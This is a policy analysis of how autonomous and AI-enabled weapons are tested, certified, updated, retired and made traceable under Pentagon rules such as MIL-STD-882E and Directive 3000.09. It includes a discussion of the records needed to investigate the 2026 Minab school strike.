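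Testing may cost somewhat less for uncrewed weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test-safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failed test without a crew puts human lives at a different kind of risk. This seems right for a small drone with an inert warhead over an empty range, where 299 flights may be affordable, but it helps less with an expensive missile. CNAS also warns that technical measures of a model may not correlate directly with how the system performs in operations, so laboratory scores are a poor substitute for these flights.

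In adversarial testing, a team looks for inputs that make the weapon fail, such as the paint patterns, decoys and false navigation signals that an enemy would use. This finds rare but exploitable faults much faster than random trials, and a single failure proves that a fault exists. It doesn't yield a failure rate, because the team picks the hardest cases on purpose. If the team finds nothing, the weapon may be robust, or the team may have missed faults for lack of time or imagination. An enemy with a captured drone could spend months looking for them.

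Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Within those limits, it is stronger than any number of trials. Engineers could prove, for example, that the munition's software never starts a dive when its estimated position is outside the approved box. The proof would not rule out a dive outside the box if an enemy fed the navigation receiver a false position. For a learned model, engineers can sometimes prove that no small change in the pixels of a given picture would alter its label. They can't prove that the model never mistakes an ambulance for a tank, because nobody has a mathematical definition of which pictures show ambulances.

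These methods work best together. Formal proof suits the simple limits on time and area, adversarial testing looks for the worst faults, simulation explores combinations of conditions, and live trials check whether the simulation can be trusted. There is no standard for how much of each a programme needs. The White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by early October 2026. It allows them to classify the methods, so outsiders may not see all of them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) already sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

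### How *MIL-STD-882E* sets the effort

The Pentagon's safety standard handles hardware and software differently. For a hardware hazard, engineers combine the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. The most severe category, "catastrophic", includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million. The lowest probability level for a hazard that hasn't been eliminated is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three million trials without a failure.

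The standard doesn't require such a demonstration for software. It describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. It therefore replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. Engineers place the software in one of five control categories, then combine that category with the severity of the worst plausible mishap to get an index from 1 to 5, where a lower number means more work.

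| How much control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way to detect a fault and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Controls it, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
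| 4. Supplies safety-related information for an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An index of 1 requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and in-depth safety testing. An index of 2 requires the same work except the code analysis, and an index of 3 also omits the design analysis. An index of 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and an index of 5 requires neither analysis nor testing.

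A munition that nobody can stop after launch falls into the first control category, and because a mistake could kill someone, it gets an index of 1. If it has an independent abort mechanism and there is enough time to use it, it moves to the second category, but the index stays at 1. (The standard calls this category "semi-autonomous", which is unrelated to the directive's use of the term.) If an operator has to confirm every attack and the system has redundant safeguards, the munition could move to the third category, where the index is 2 and nobody has to analyse the code. That reduction makes sense only if the operator would catch the software's mistakes rather than approve every proposed attack.

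Decision-support software is harder to classify. Software that only informs a decision belongs in the fourth category, with an index of 3 if a mishap could be fatal. But the standard puts software in the second category if it displays information that requires an operator to act immediately to prevent a mishap. A programme could therefore reduce its workload by describing a targeting display as merely informative.

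A programme can continue without completing the required work. If the tasks for an index of 1 are incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior authority can accept the risk.

The main weakness for learned models is that checking the code carefully may reveal little about how the model behaves. An image recogniser's code mostly does arithmetic on millions of numbers set by training. An engineer could check every line and still not know why the model confuses ambulances with tanks. Finding out would require looking at the training images and the test results. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard more generally for providing a method for classifying hazards but little guidance on which specific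 measures each level of risk calls for.

Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the Army's aviation and missile safety office, judged that current safety requirements were probably not adapted to AI. Mutuel recommends adding system-theoretic process analysis, a method that looks for unsafe commands even when no component has failed. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls the system, and ask how each command could cause harm. A command can be dangerous if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. For the munition, analysts would identify the danger of an abort command that arrives a second after impact, even though the radio, button and software all worked. When the office applied the method to its plans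 for future helicopters and the drones they launch, it found missing interfaces and generated new test cases. Mutuel still considers the method an incomplete solution.

The edition in force is *MIL-STD-882E* with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the change added a definition of civilian harm and included measures against it in the requirements a programme may have to identify. The plan that prompted the change asked for safety reviews to cover features such as a pre-planned abort after launch. Hales's summary of the new text doesn't mention the abort feature, so the change seems to have added a general duty and left specific design choices to programmes.

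A new edition of MIL-STD-882E has been under discussion for years. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow if the group recommended it and a Pentagon council approved. Mutuel's briefing lists AI and civilian harm among the planned topics. 882F does not appear to have come out yet. The Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a supplement on 1 May that still refers to 882E with Change 1, and GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue of standards marks that version as the most current in its entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

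### Can anyone certify a weapon for open environments?

Some people conclude from this that no feasible test programme could certify an autonomous weapon for an open environment, where nobody can list in advance what the weapon will meet. The argument starts with the number of situations. If ten factors matter, such as lighting, smoke, terrain and target type, and each has just three settings, there are 59,049 combinations. Showing separately for each combination that the failure rate is below 1% would take almost 18 million trials without a failure. A real battlefield has more than ten factors, and testers don't know all of them.

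Testers rarely try every combination. About 15 well-chosen trials can include every pair of settings of those ten factors. Testers can also divide situations into classes that should produce the same behaviour and try one example from each. But 15 trials can't demonstrate a low failure rate, and they may miss a fault that only appears when smoke, mud and a low sun coincide. The classes can also be wrong. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that proposes two moves. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester could put both into the class "reassign a unit", try only the first, and miss the danger of the second. With a learned model, nobody can be sure which situations will produce the same behaviour.

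The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. The department's 2025 guidebook warns that opaque AI components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. It also describes requirements for autonomous systems as often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. A tester can't establish that a weapon performs "as required" if the requirement is vague.

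The usual reply is that a weapon doesn't have to be certified for every use. A ship's defence system might be approved only against fast incoming missiles over open sea, when no friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby. The range of speeds, angles and weather is still large, but testers can describe it and sample from it. Richard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agentic AI. They think the documented methods don't support broad claims about a whole system's behaviour, but could support narrower ones, such as claims about a bounded set of missions, provided that the newer methods mature. The guidebook's "task-based certification" is a similar approach.

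A second reply is that the new weapon should be compared with human crews or existing weapons, which also sometimes attack the wrong object. Suppose crews with today's missiles do so in 5% of engagements under certain conditions. Fifty-nine trials without an error would then be enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the new weapon has a lower error rate under those conditions. An army that rejected it because nobody could prove an error rate of one in a million would keep using a weapon that attacks the wrong object more often.

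It is reasonable to compare the drones' error rate with that of human crews, but the army then has to run trials to measure the crews' rate under the same conditions. Even if the average rates are equal, the patterns of error can differ. Human crews make varied mistakes, and one crew may notice what another missed, but a thousand drones running the same model could all make the same mistake on the same day if the enemy has found an effective decoy. Commanders may reasonably want a lower average error rate from the drones to compensate for that risk.

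The case against certification is convincing for a munition that searches a city for several hours with no restriction on what it may attack. Testers can't say which population of situations their trials represent, so a failure rate from those trials has no clear meaning. The case is much weaker for the ship's defence system. Most proposed weapons fall between these two, and the main difficulty is keeping them within the conditions their testers tried. A geographic limit can keep the munition over the desert, but it can't keep ambulances out or stop the enemy from repainting tanks. Approval for narrow conditions therefore depends on the army noticing when the conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) treats monitoring after deployment as a potential remedy and measures whether the detectors respond and how late.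 Richard and colleagues suggest putting an expiry condition on test evidence and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

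## Keeping test evidence valid from design to retirement

Test evidence describes one version of a weapon in one set of conditions. Suppose an army finishes its trials of a loitering munition in March. By September, engineers have retrained the image model twice, the enemy has begun draping netting over its tanks, and the brigade using the weapon has moved from desert to farmland. The March results are still accurate, but only for the earlier model, tanks without netting, and desert terrain.

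Evidence can go out of date even if nobody modifies the weapon. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to destroy stationary targets such as buildings. Crews later needed to hit moving vehicles, so they worked out ways to do it with the same bomb. An autonomous weapon has no operator in continuous control to make such adjustments, so according to the guidebook, testers will have to show whether a new use works.

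Some systems also keep learning after deployment, so a test gives only a "snapshot" of them. In the guidebook's example, an autonomous vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change, but it could affect how the vehicle crosses any brown terrain. The guidebook describes this kind of learning as not yet widespread, so deliberate retraining by engineers is the more common problem.

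### From the first review to the retests

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 addresses the problem with two senior reviews and a set of testing rules. The testing rules, in Section 3, apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The reviews apply only to some autonomous weapons, because the directive allows exemptions and waivers. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

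| Subject | What officials verify before formal development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training let them do so |
| Time and area | The weapon finishes engagements within the intended limits, or else stops or gets operator input | No separate check |
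| Non-targets | The design and planned use account for risks to them | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures are in place, along with a monitoring regime |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed reliability and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is adequate, and operators have clear controls and deactivation procedures |
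| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

The first review mostly examines designs and plans, and the second, before fielding, mostly examines results. Two of the design checks, on limits of time and area and on risks to non-targets, have no direct counterpart in the second review. Testers still have to cover the time and area limits, because the directive's general policy requires tests to give sufficient confidence in them. That policy doesn't mention risks to non-targets separately, so if trials showed that the munition endangered ambulances more than its designers had assumed, officials would have to raise this as a question of reliability, failures or law.

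After the first formal round of operational testing, Section 3 still requires the programme to collect data from the system and test any further change to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Engineers call this regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether something that used to work has stopped working. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor whether changes in the weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests.

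The directive doesn't define "critical safety features". If a programme counts only the abort command and the geographic limit, an update could pass even though the new model mistakes twice as many ambulances for tanks. It makes more sense to count the model's ability to recognise protected vehicles as well, since a failure there leads directly to an unintended engagement.

### Operating states and transitions

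Section 3 also requires the tests to identify any new "operating states". The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which in practice can mean what the weapon is doing at a given moment. A state transition matrix shows which states can follow which. A simplified version of the loitering munition might have four states:

| Current state | Can go to Search? | Can go to Track? | Can go to Attack? | Can go to Return? |
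|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes, if the operator confirms | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes, if the operator aborts |
| Return | No | No | No | – |

In this design, the drone can attack only from the Track state and can't attack on its way home. If engineers add a fifth state, such as a night search that uses only the infrared camera, Section 3 calls for tests of how the drone behaves in that state. The Pentagon's director of operational testing is in charge of these tests.

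Suppose engineers instead let a returning drone resume its search if it has enough battery left. They change the cell from Return to Search from "No" to "Yes" and leave the Attack column alone. A recalled drone can now go from Return to Search, then to Track, then to Attack. Testers who try only the new transition will see the drone search as designed and miss this path to Attack. A change to the matrix can therefore create untested sequences, which is presumably why the directive provides that such a change "may require" a new operational test of the whole system. The number of possible transitions also rises quickly with the number of states, from 12 for four states to 380 for 20.

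This scheme works less well for learned models. Retraining the munition's image model changes only which objects cause the drone to start tracking, so all four states and every cell of the matrix stay the same. If the new model tracks ambulances, testers who look only for new states and transitions will miss the fault, leaving only the general regression tests to catch it. A programme could include the model's version number in the definition of each state, but then every retraining would create new states to test. The directive leaves this choice open, so one programme could define four states for a drone while another defines 400 for the same drone.

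### Which changes need a new senior review

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both senior reviews again if it differs "substantially" from the original in its algorithms, intended missions, operating environments, targets, or likely enemy countermeasures, and the difference puts it "outside the scope of what was previously approved".

Whether a retrained model falls within the earlier approval therefore depends largely on how officials worded it. Approval of "a model that recognises armoured vehicles" would cover almost any retrained model, while approval of one version trained on one dataset would cover almost none. Programme managers who plan frequent updates have a reason to ask for a broad approval, but they should then need evidence from a wider range of conditions.

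Suppose engineers add 5,000 pictures of ambulances to the training set and retrain the classifier. It is unclear whether this changes the weapon's "algorithms". The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also known as manual 5000.101, defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining changes the model but not the algorithm, and the directive's list of triggers includes neither models nor data. But Section 3 of the directive refers to reprogramming algorithms "on new input data", which suggests a broader meaning. The broader meaning fits the directive's purpose better, because a change to the model can endanger an ambulance as much as a change to the algorithm can. Even under that meaning, a single round of retraining for the same targets and missions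 would probably not need a new senior review.

A new model with a lower average error rate would still need careful retesting, because it can make mistakes the old one didn't. Suppose the old model mislabels 100 of 10,000 test images and the new one mislabels 80. The new model may have corrected 60 of the old errors and introduced 40 new ones. Testers would discover those 40 only if they compared the two models image by image. According to the manual, repeated training on the same inputs can also produce different models, so engineers can't assume that a model is safe just because they trained it the same way as the last one.

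The rule may not cover a move to a new theatre, even though the list includes operating environments. It applies to "modified versions" of a weapon, and a brigade can take its drones from the desert to a city without changing any code. A review before formal development also makes little sense for a finished weapon. A separate rule requires combatant commanders, who lead US forces in a region or for a particular function, to use weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and approval. A commander who sent desert-tested drones into a city would probably break that rule, whether or not the drones counted as modified.

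Smaller moves are harder to judge. The guidebook gives the example of an autonomous vehicle designed for fully marked American roads that the military then needs on unmarked roads or in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the other side. Testers should give more weight to what the software relies on, such as lane markings, than to how different the two places look to a person.

The enemy can introduce a new decoy without any change to the drone. The list refers to "expected" countermeasures, so the relevant change arguably happens when the army learns about the decoy. If officials approved the drone after tests against inflatable tanks, the approval probably covers a better-painted inflatable. It may not cover a decoy with a heater and a radar reflector, because that could fool two sensors at once. A senior review for every new decoy would be impractical in a long war. It would be more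 sensible to run extra tests under Section 3 and save the senior review for decoys that undermine an assumption behind the approval.

The directive doesn't assign anyone to decide whether a change is substantial, although a working group of Pentagon officials can advise a service that asks. Programmes have to document a decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review, but they don't have to document a decision that a change was too small to need that review. The directive also doesn't require the army to stop using a fielded weapon while officials consider whether a change is substantial.

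These rules may change soon. According to CSIS, the White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. No updated text appears to be public. A subcommittee's proposals for the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require procedures for rapid fielding after "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context", as well as periodic re-evaluation. This wording would settle whether changes to models and data count, but "material" is as vague as "substantially".

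### Fast updates and slow tests

As well as retests, the directive requires tests of every weapon that uses AI to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. For weapons that go through senior review, testers must also show before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behaviour.

The directive doesn't specify how fast this is, and a fixed deadline would be hard to set because a fault that wastes battery power can wait longer than one that endangers ambulances. But a demonstration is useful only if it times the whole process: noticing the fault, collecting and labelling new images, retraining, retesting, approving the update and loading it onto every drone. If engineers can retrain the model in six hours but half the drones are at forward positions with no data link, those drones will keep the fault much longer.

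In *Winning by the Rules* (2026), Wood and Hamilton describe forces in the Ukraine war adapting on timescales of days. This covers drones and other platforms, software, electronic warfare and doctrine together, so it can't be used to infer how often any particular drone gets a new targeting model. Wood and Hamilton also argue that testing a learned system can take longer than developing the next version.

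If the army needs 299 flights of the munition without a failure and can fly 30 a day on its range, the test takes ten days. With a new model every week, engineers would replace each version before its test was over. A faster range would help, but frequent testing also gives unacceptable versions more chances to pass by luck. If every weekly version for three months has an unacceptable failure rate, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of the 13 passes is about 49% (1 − 0.95^13).

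Keeping the old model in use during testing is also dangerous if that model has a known fault. Suppose the current model attacks the wrong object in 3% of engagements. Nine in ten weekly updates would cut this to 1%, but the rest would raise it to 10%. If the army releases each update immediately, the average error rate is 1.9%. If it tests each update for the whole week, the rate stays at 3%. If it runs a one-day test that catches half of the bad updates, and keeps the old model when the test finds a problem, the average over the week is about 1.8%. With these invented numbers, a one-day test is slightly better than none and much better than a week-long one. The week-long test would be better if bad updates were more common or more harmful.

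Engineers can also reduce how much they have to retest. The guidebook's recommended methods include "code isolation", which separates critical software from the rest. If the munition's area limit runs in separate software, retraining the image model can't alter it. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to automate as much as possible and to keep a separate set of test data that developers never see, because developers could otherwise gradually tune each new version to the test. The manual also requires test organisations to support ways of reverting to an earlier version or a "safer mode" if a fielded system performs badly. Reverting won't help if the enemy has learned to fool the earlier version, but a more restricted mode might. These procedures focus on models trained on labelled examples, and the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns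 by trial and error.

Wood and Hamilton suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review can run alongside development. This seems a good way to catch problems early, because a defect found only when the weapon is ready to deploy may force engineers to redo every version built on top of it. But the advisers would give input only at the company's discretion, so the government would still need its own tests.

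The Pentagon's software rules have changed in a similar way. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, covers most military software, including software embedded in other equipment, but not early research and prototypes. (*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) explains that the Trump administration prefers this name for the Department of Defense.) Under the instruction, the services must treat testing as "continuous activities, not final gates" and delegate decisions to the lowest practical level. They must also set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them during use.

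The instruction encourages developers to use AI to write software, but holds them fully accountable for the result. They must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security. This review is a useful safeguard if the reviewer has time to understand each change, which is doubtful when AI tools can write code much faster than people can read it.

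It's less clear whether the rule on human approval applies when engineers retrain a weapon's image model. The training software changes millions of numbers automatically, so the result could count as an AI-generated change, but the surrounding rules are mostly about code. Either way, whoever approves a retrained model would have to rely on test results. The instruction also leaves the directive's two senior reviews in place.

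### Retirement

None of these documents contains a full procedure for retiring an AI-capable weapon. The directive's scope ends with the weapon's use, and the testing manual requires a plan to sustain a fielded system but not one to withdraw it. The House proposals list retirement as a stage in the life of software, but only in a section that covers which funds the Pentagon can spend at each stage.

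To withdraw a faulty model, the army has to find every copy. If 60 of its 1,000 drones are in sealed containers when the rest update over a network, a brigade that opens those containers a year later could launch the faulty version. A control station that blocks the launch of withdrawn versions would prevent this, but the directive doesn't require one. The House Armed Services Committee text would create a registry of version histories, but only for AI on platforms that several parts of the Pentagon share, so it would not cover a model that belongs to a single weapon programme. The army should also keep a protected copy of each withdrawn model for investigators, who may need to examine it.

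A drone that crashes without exploding leaves behind live explosives and a copy of its model. The directive requires anti-tamper measures, which can make the model harder to extract. But it doesn't require lost drones to erase their software or disarm themselves, as some landmines do after a set time. It also excludes unexploded ordnance, so it arguably stops applying to a drone that has failed to explode. Other military rules presumably cover the explosives.

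A captured drone can also weaken the test evidence for the rest of the fleet, because the enemy can search the drone's copy of the model for weaknesses. The army should therefore consider retesting as soon as it learns of the capture, without waiting for new decoys or paint patterns to appear on the battlefield.

Destroying the drones doesn't dispose of the model, because the manufacturer and the test centres still have copies. For software that the Pentagon rents as an online service, the Department of War instruction recommends contracts that provide for the return and destruction of data when they end. It makes no similar recommendation for a model inside a weapon. Even after every copy of the model is gone, its training data can cause errors in later models. If ambulances are labelled as trucks in some of the images, and engineers use those images to train the replacement, it may make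 the same mistakes. When the army retires a model because of bad data, it should also find out which other models were trained on that data.

Drones that the United States has sold or given to other countries are harder to withdraw. The directive leaves approval of these transfers to existing technology security and foreign disclosure procedures. It doesn't require the United States to tell the recipient about the limits of its tests, send updates or warn of faults discovered later, although individual sales agreements may. South Africa never got such a warning from the maker of the Lohatla gun, and a foreign army could similarly keep flying a model that the US Army had withdrawn as dangerous. It might also face different terrain and enemies, so the American test results might not apply even if the drones were identical.

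The instruction requires the services to manage records during and after the life of the software, following approved schedules for how long to keep each type of record, but it doesn't set a number of years. If the retention period starts when the US Army retires the software, it could end while another country is still using the drones, and the training and test records might no longer exist when someone investigates a later strike. It would be safer to start the period when the last known copy leaves service anywhere.

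## Which records make a weapon traceable

Investigators of a strike that went wrong need two sets of records. Development records cover the weapon's requirements, the sources of its training data, each version of its model, its test results and its approvals. Use records cover a particular mission: the sensor inputs, the software's outputs, the operator's actions, the commander's orders and the software version running at the time. The Pentagon's traceability principle is mostly about development, so an army could follow it carefully and still be unable to work out what happened during a particular mission.

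The version number connects the two sets of records. Suppose the army has excellent training records for five versions of the loitering munition's image model, and one of the drones attacks an ambulance. If nobody recorded which version that drone carried, the investigator doesn't know which training records to examine. Assuming it carried the newest version is risky, because some drones may have missed an update.

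Traceability is different from explainability, which is the ability to say, in terms a person can follow, why a model gave a particular answer. An investigator may establish that the model labelled an ambulance a tank at 14:22:05 with 94% confidence without knowing why. Traceability is also different from accountability, which means that somebody has to answer for the result. An army can hold a commander responsible without any logs, and keeping complete logs doesn't ensure that anyone is held responsible. But good records make accountability fairer, because they help to distinguish an operator who ignored a warning from one who never received it.

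### The records behind one wrong engagement

Suppose the brigade launches the drone with the written order from the earlier example, which tells it to ask the operator if the formation of tanks scatters. At 14:22 the drone dives at an armoured ambulance. An investigator would want roughly these records:

| Time | Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | Requirements and approved conditions of use | Was the weapon meant for places with ambulances? |
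| Months before | Training images, their labels and their sources | How many ambulances had the model seen, and under what label? |
| Months before | Test results and approvals for each version | How often did the model make this mistake in tests, and who accepted that? |
| The day before | The drone's update history | Which version flew? |
| 14:00 | The reconnaissance photograph | Were there really tanks? |
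| 14:05 | The commander's order | What did the commander intend? |
| 14:08 | The settings entered at launch | Did they match the order? |
| 14:22:04 | Camera image, position and clock reading | What was in view, and was the drone inside its limits? |
| 14:22:05 | The model's label and confidence, and any alarm | Did the model or the monitor make a mistake? |
| 14:22:06 | A copy of the operator's screen | What could the operator have known? |
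| 14:22:09 | The operator's commands and the state of the radio link | Did the operator approve or abort, and did the command arrive? |
| 14:22:17 | Last signal from the drone, and any film of the impact | What did it hit? |
| Afterwards | Damage assessment and witness statements | Whom did it harm? |

Most of the answers come from comparing these records. If the model's label was "tank" and the training set contained hardly any ambulances, the data are the likely cause. If the label was "ambulance" and the drone attacked anyway, the fault is in the software that acts on the label. If the drone detected that the formation had scattered but no question appeared on the operator's screen, the problem is in the display or the radio link. If the settings allowed an attack without asking the operator, somebody entered them wrongly. Retraining the model would fix only the first of these faults.

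The clocks also have to agree. Suppose the drone can no longer abort after a certain point in its dive, and the operator sends the abort command two seconds too late. If the drone's clock is three seconds fast, the command will appear in the logs one second before that point, as if the drone had received it in time and failed to respond.

### The limits of logging

A log can store the model's label, its confidence and even the intermediate numbers in its calculations, but none of these explains why the model chose that label. The most useful remedy is to replay the stored image through an archived copy of the same model. If the replay gives the same label, engineers can edit the image and see when the label changes, for example by removing the smoke, painting out the red cross or replacing the sand with grass. If the model recognises the ambulance only once the smoke is gone, smoke probably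 contributed to the mistake. These tests give evidence about what the model responds to, but not a full explanation, partly because an edited image may be unlike anything in the training data.

Replay works best with the exact image, model and surrounding software. If the drone saved compressed video, the pixels in the laboratory will differ slightly from the ones the model processed in flight. Different chips can also round numbers differently. The difference rarely matters, but a drone that attacks at any score above 0.900 might have scored 0.901 in the air and 0.899 on the laboratory's computer. The army therefore has to keep old hardware and software as well as old models, which gets expensive if it retrains the model every week.

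A second limit is that a loitering munition destroys its onboard recorder when it detonates as intended. Airliners carry recorders that can survive a crash, but a hardened recorder would add weight and cost to a cheap weapon, and it would land where the enemy is more likely than an investigator to find it.

One possible example is an Indian loitering munition that ran out of fuel while searching for radars near Sargodha, Pakistan, during Operation Sindoor in 2025. *Kirana Hills Strike* (Sharma, 2026) reports that more than a year later, General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said the munition may have accidentally hit Kirana Hills, a site linked with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Perhaps the munition left no usable record of where it fell, or perhaps the general preferred to be vague about a sensitive site.

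A drone can avoid losing its records on impact by transmitting them beforehand. Suppose its link carries one megabit per second. An uncompressed thermal image of 640 by 512 pixels, at one byte per pixel, takes 2.6 seconds to send, so the drone could send three during an eight-second dive. Uncompressed video at 30 images per second would need almost 80 times the link's capacity. Labels, positions and commands need very little capacity, so the drone can send those continuously and then send the image that triggered the attack.

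When a drone transmits its records, an enemy can detect the signal and find the drone. Transmission also fails when the enemy jams the link, and jamming is one of the conditions in which weapons are likely to malfunction. An army could block the drone from attacking until the control station confirms that it has the record, but then anyone with a jammer could stop an attack. That risk is probably too great for a munition that hunts tanks in open desert. It is easier to justify in a town, where mistakes are more likely to kill civilians.

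A unit may also alter records to hide a mistake, a manufacturer to avoid blame, or an intruder to hide a break-in. Signed logs make such tampering detectable. For each new entry, the software calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the entry combined with the previous entry's hash, and signs it with a secret key stored in the drone. If somebody later changes "tank" to "ambulance" in one entry, that entry no longer matches its signed hash, which shows where the log was altered.

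Someone can still tamper with the log by deleting the last ten entries, which leaves a shorter chain that looks valid. To expose this, the drone has to send its latest fingerprint regularly to an office outside the unit. A signature also can't show that an entry was true, since a drone with a spoofed navigation receiver will sign a false position. The calculations take little computing power, but it is harder to manage a separate key for each of several thousand drones and to cancel the keys of captured ones.

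### The Minab school strike

The most prominent recent test of traceability was a US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike did not involve an autonomous weapon. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security concluded that the weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile fired from ships.

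The AI was in the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Maven was a decision-support system, so people decided whether to attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that during the war Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, found the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested routes and munitions.

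Press accounts mostly agree that the strike relied on outdated information. Hürriyet Daily News reported in March that, according to a preliminary inquiry, US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once been part of a naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the LA Times. The military therefore had a record that might have prevented the strike, but it apparently never reached the commanders.

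Accounts differ on what the software contributed. Bloomberg's sources in the internal review said that Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day of the war and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, according to EconoTimes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In an interview covered by Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, also denied more generally that AI picks the targets.

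Earlier reports had blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials said that the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

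Bloomberg's account is better evidence on whether Maven recommended the site, because its sources took part in the review, while Albergotti's mostly described how the military usually selects targets. But Bloomberg's sources are anonymous, and the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Analysts may have left the wrong label in the database, Maven may have recommended the site because of that label, and reviewers may have approved it too quickly. If so, Palantir could still say that its software had worked as designed.

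Several records would help to settle these questions:

| Open question | Record that would help to settle it |
|---|---|
| Did Maven recommend the school, or did people take it from an existing list? | Maven's recommendations for that day, with the origin of each target |
| Why did the old label survive? | The edit history of the site's database entry, and the 2019 note |
| Should Maven have warned that the data were old? | Its requirements and test results |
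| Did it display a warning, or the date of the images? | A copy of what the reviewers saw |
| Did the reviewers really check? | Their actions, the time they spent, and any request for a comparison of old and new images |
| What did the language model Claude contribute? | Its inputs and answers about the site |

Claude, made by Anthropic, was part of Maven at the time. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times reported that it doesn't directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Saved inputs and answers could show which description fits this site, but not why Claude gave those answers.

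The public doesn't know how many of these records exist. AP (2026) reports that the US military had evidence about the strike almost immediately but had published no findings more than 120 days later. In July, three sources told CNN that the inquiry had been with a military command for months and that leaders had held off on ordering a standard intelligence review (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still hadn't published its findings by 23 October, and EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. Better logs would not have prevented this delay, because the organisation under investigation decides whether to publish.

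Records of what reviewers saw will matter more as software takes over the steps after approval. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated so that a person approves a target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targeting information on a phone or tablet. If that approval is the last human decision before the weapon fires, a log that contains only the word "approved" provides very little evidence of whether the soldier exercised any judgment.

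### The proposed duty to keep records

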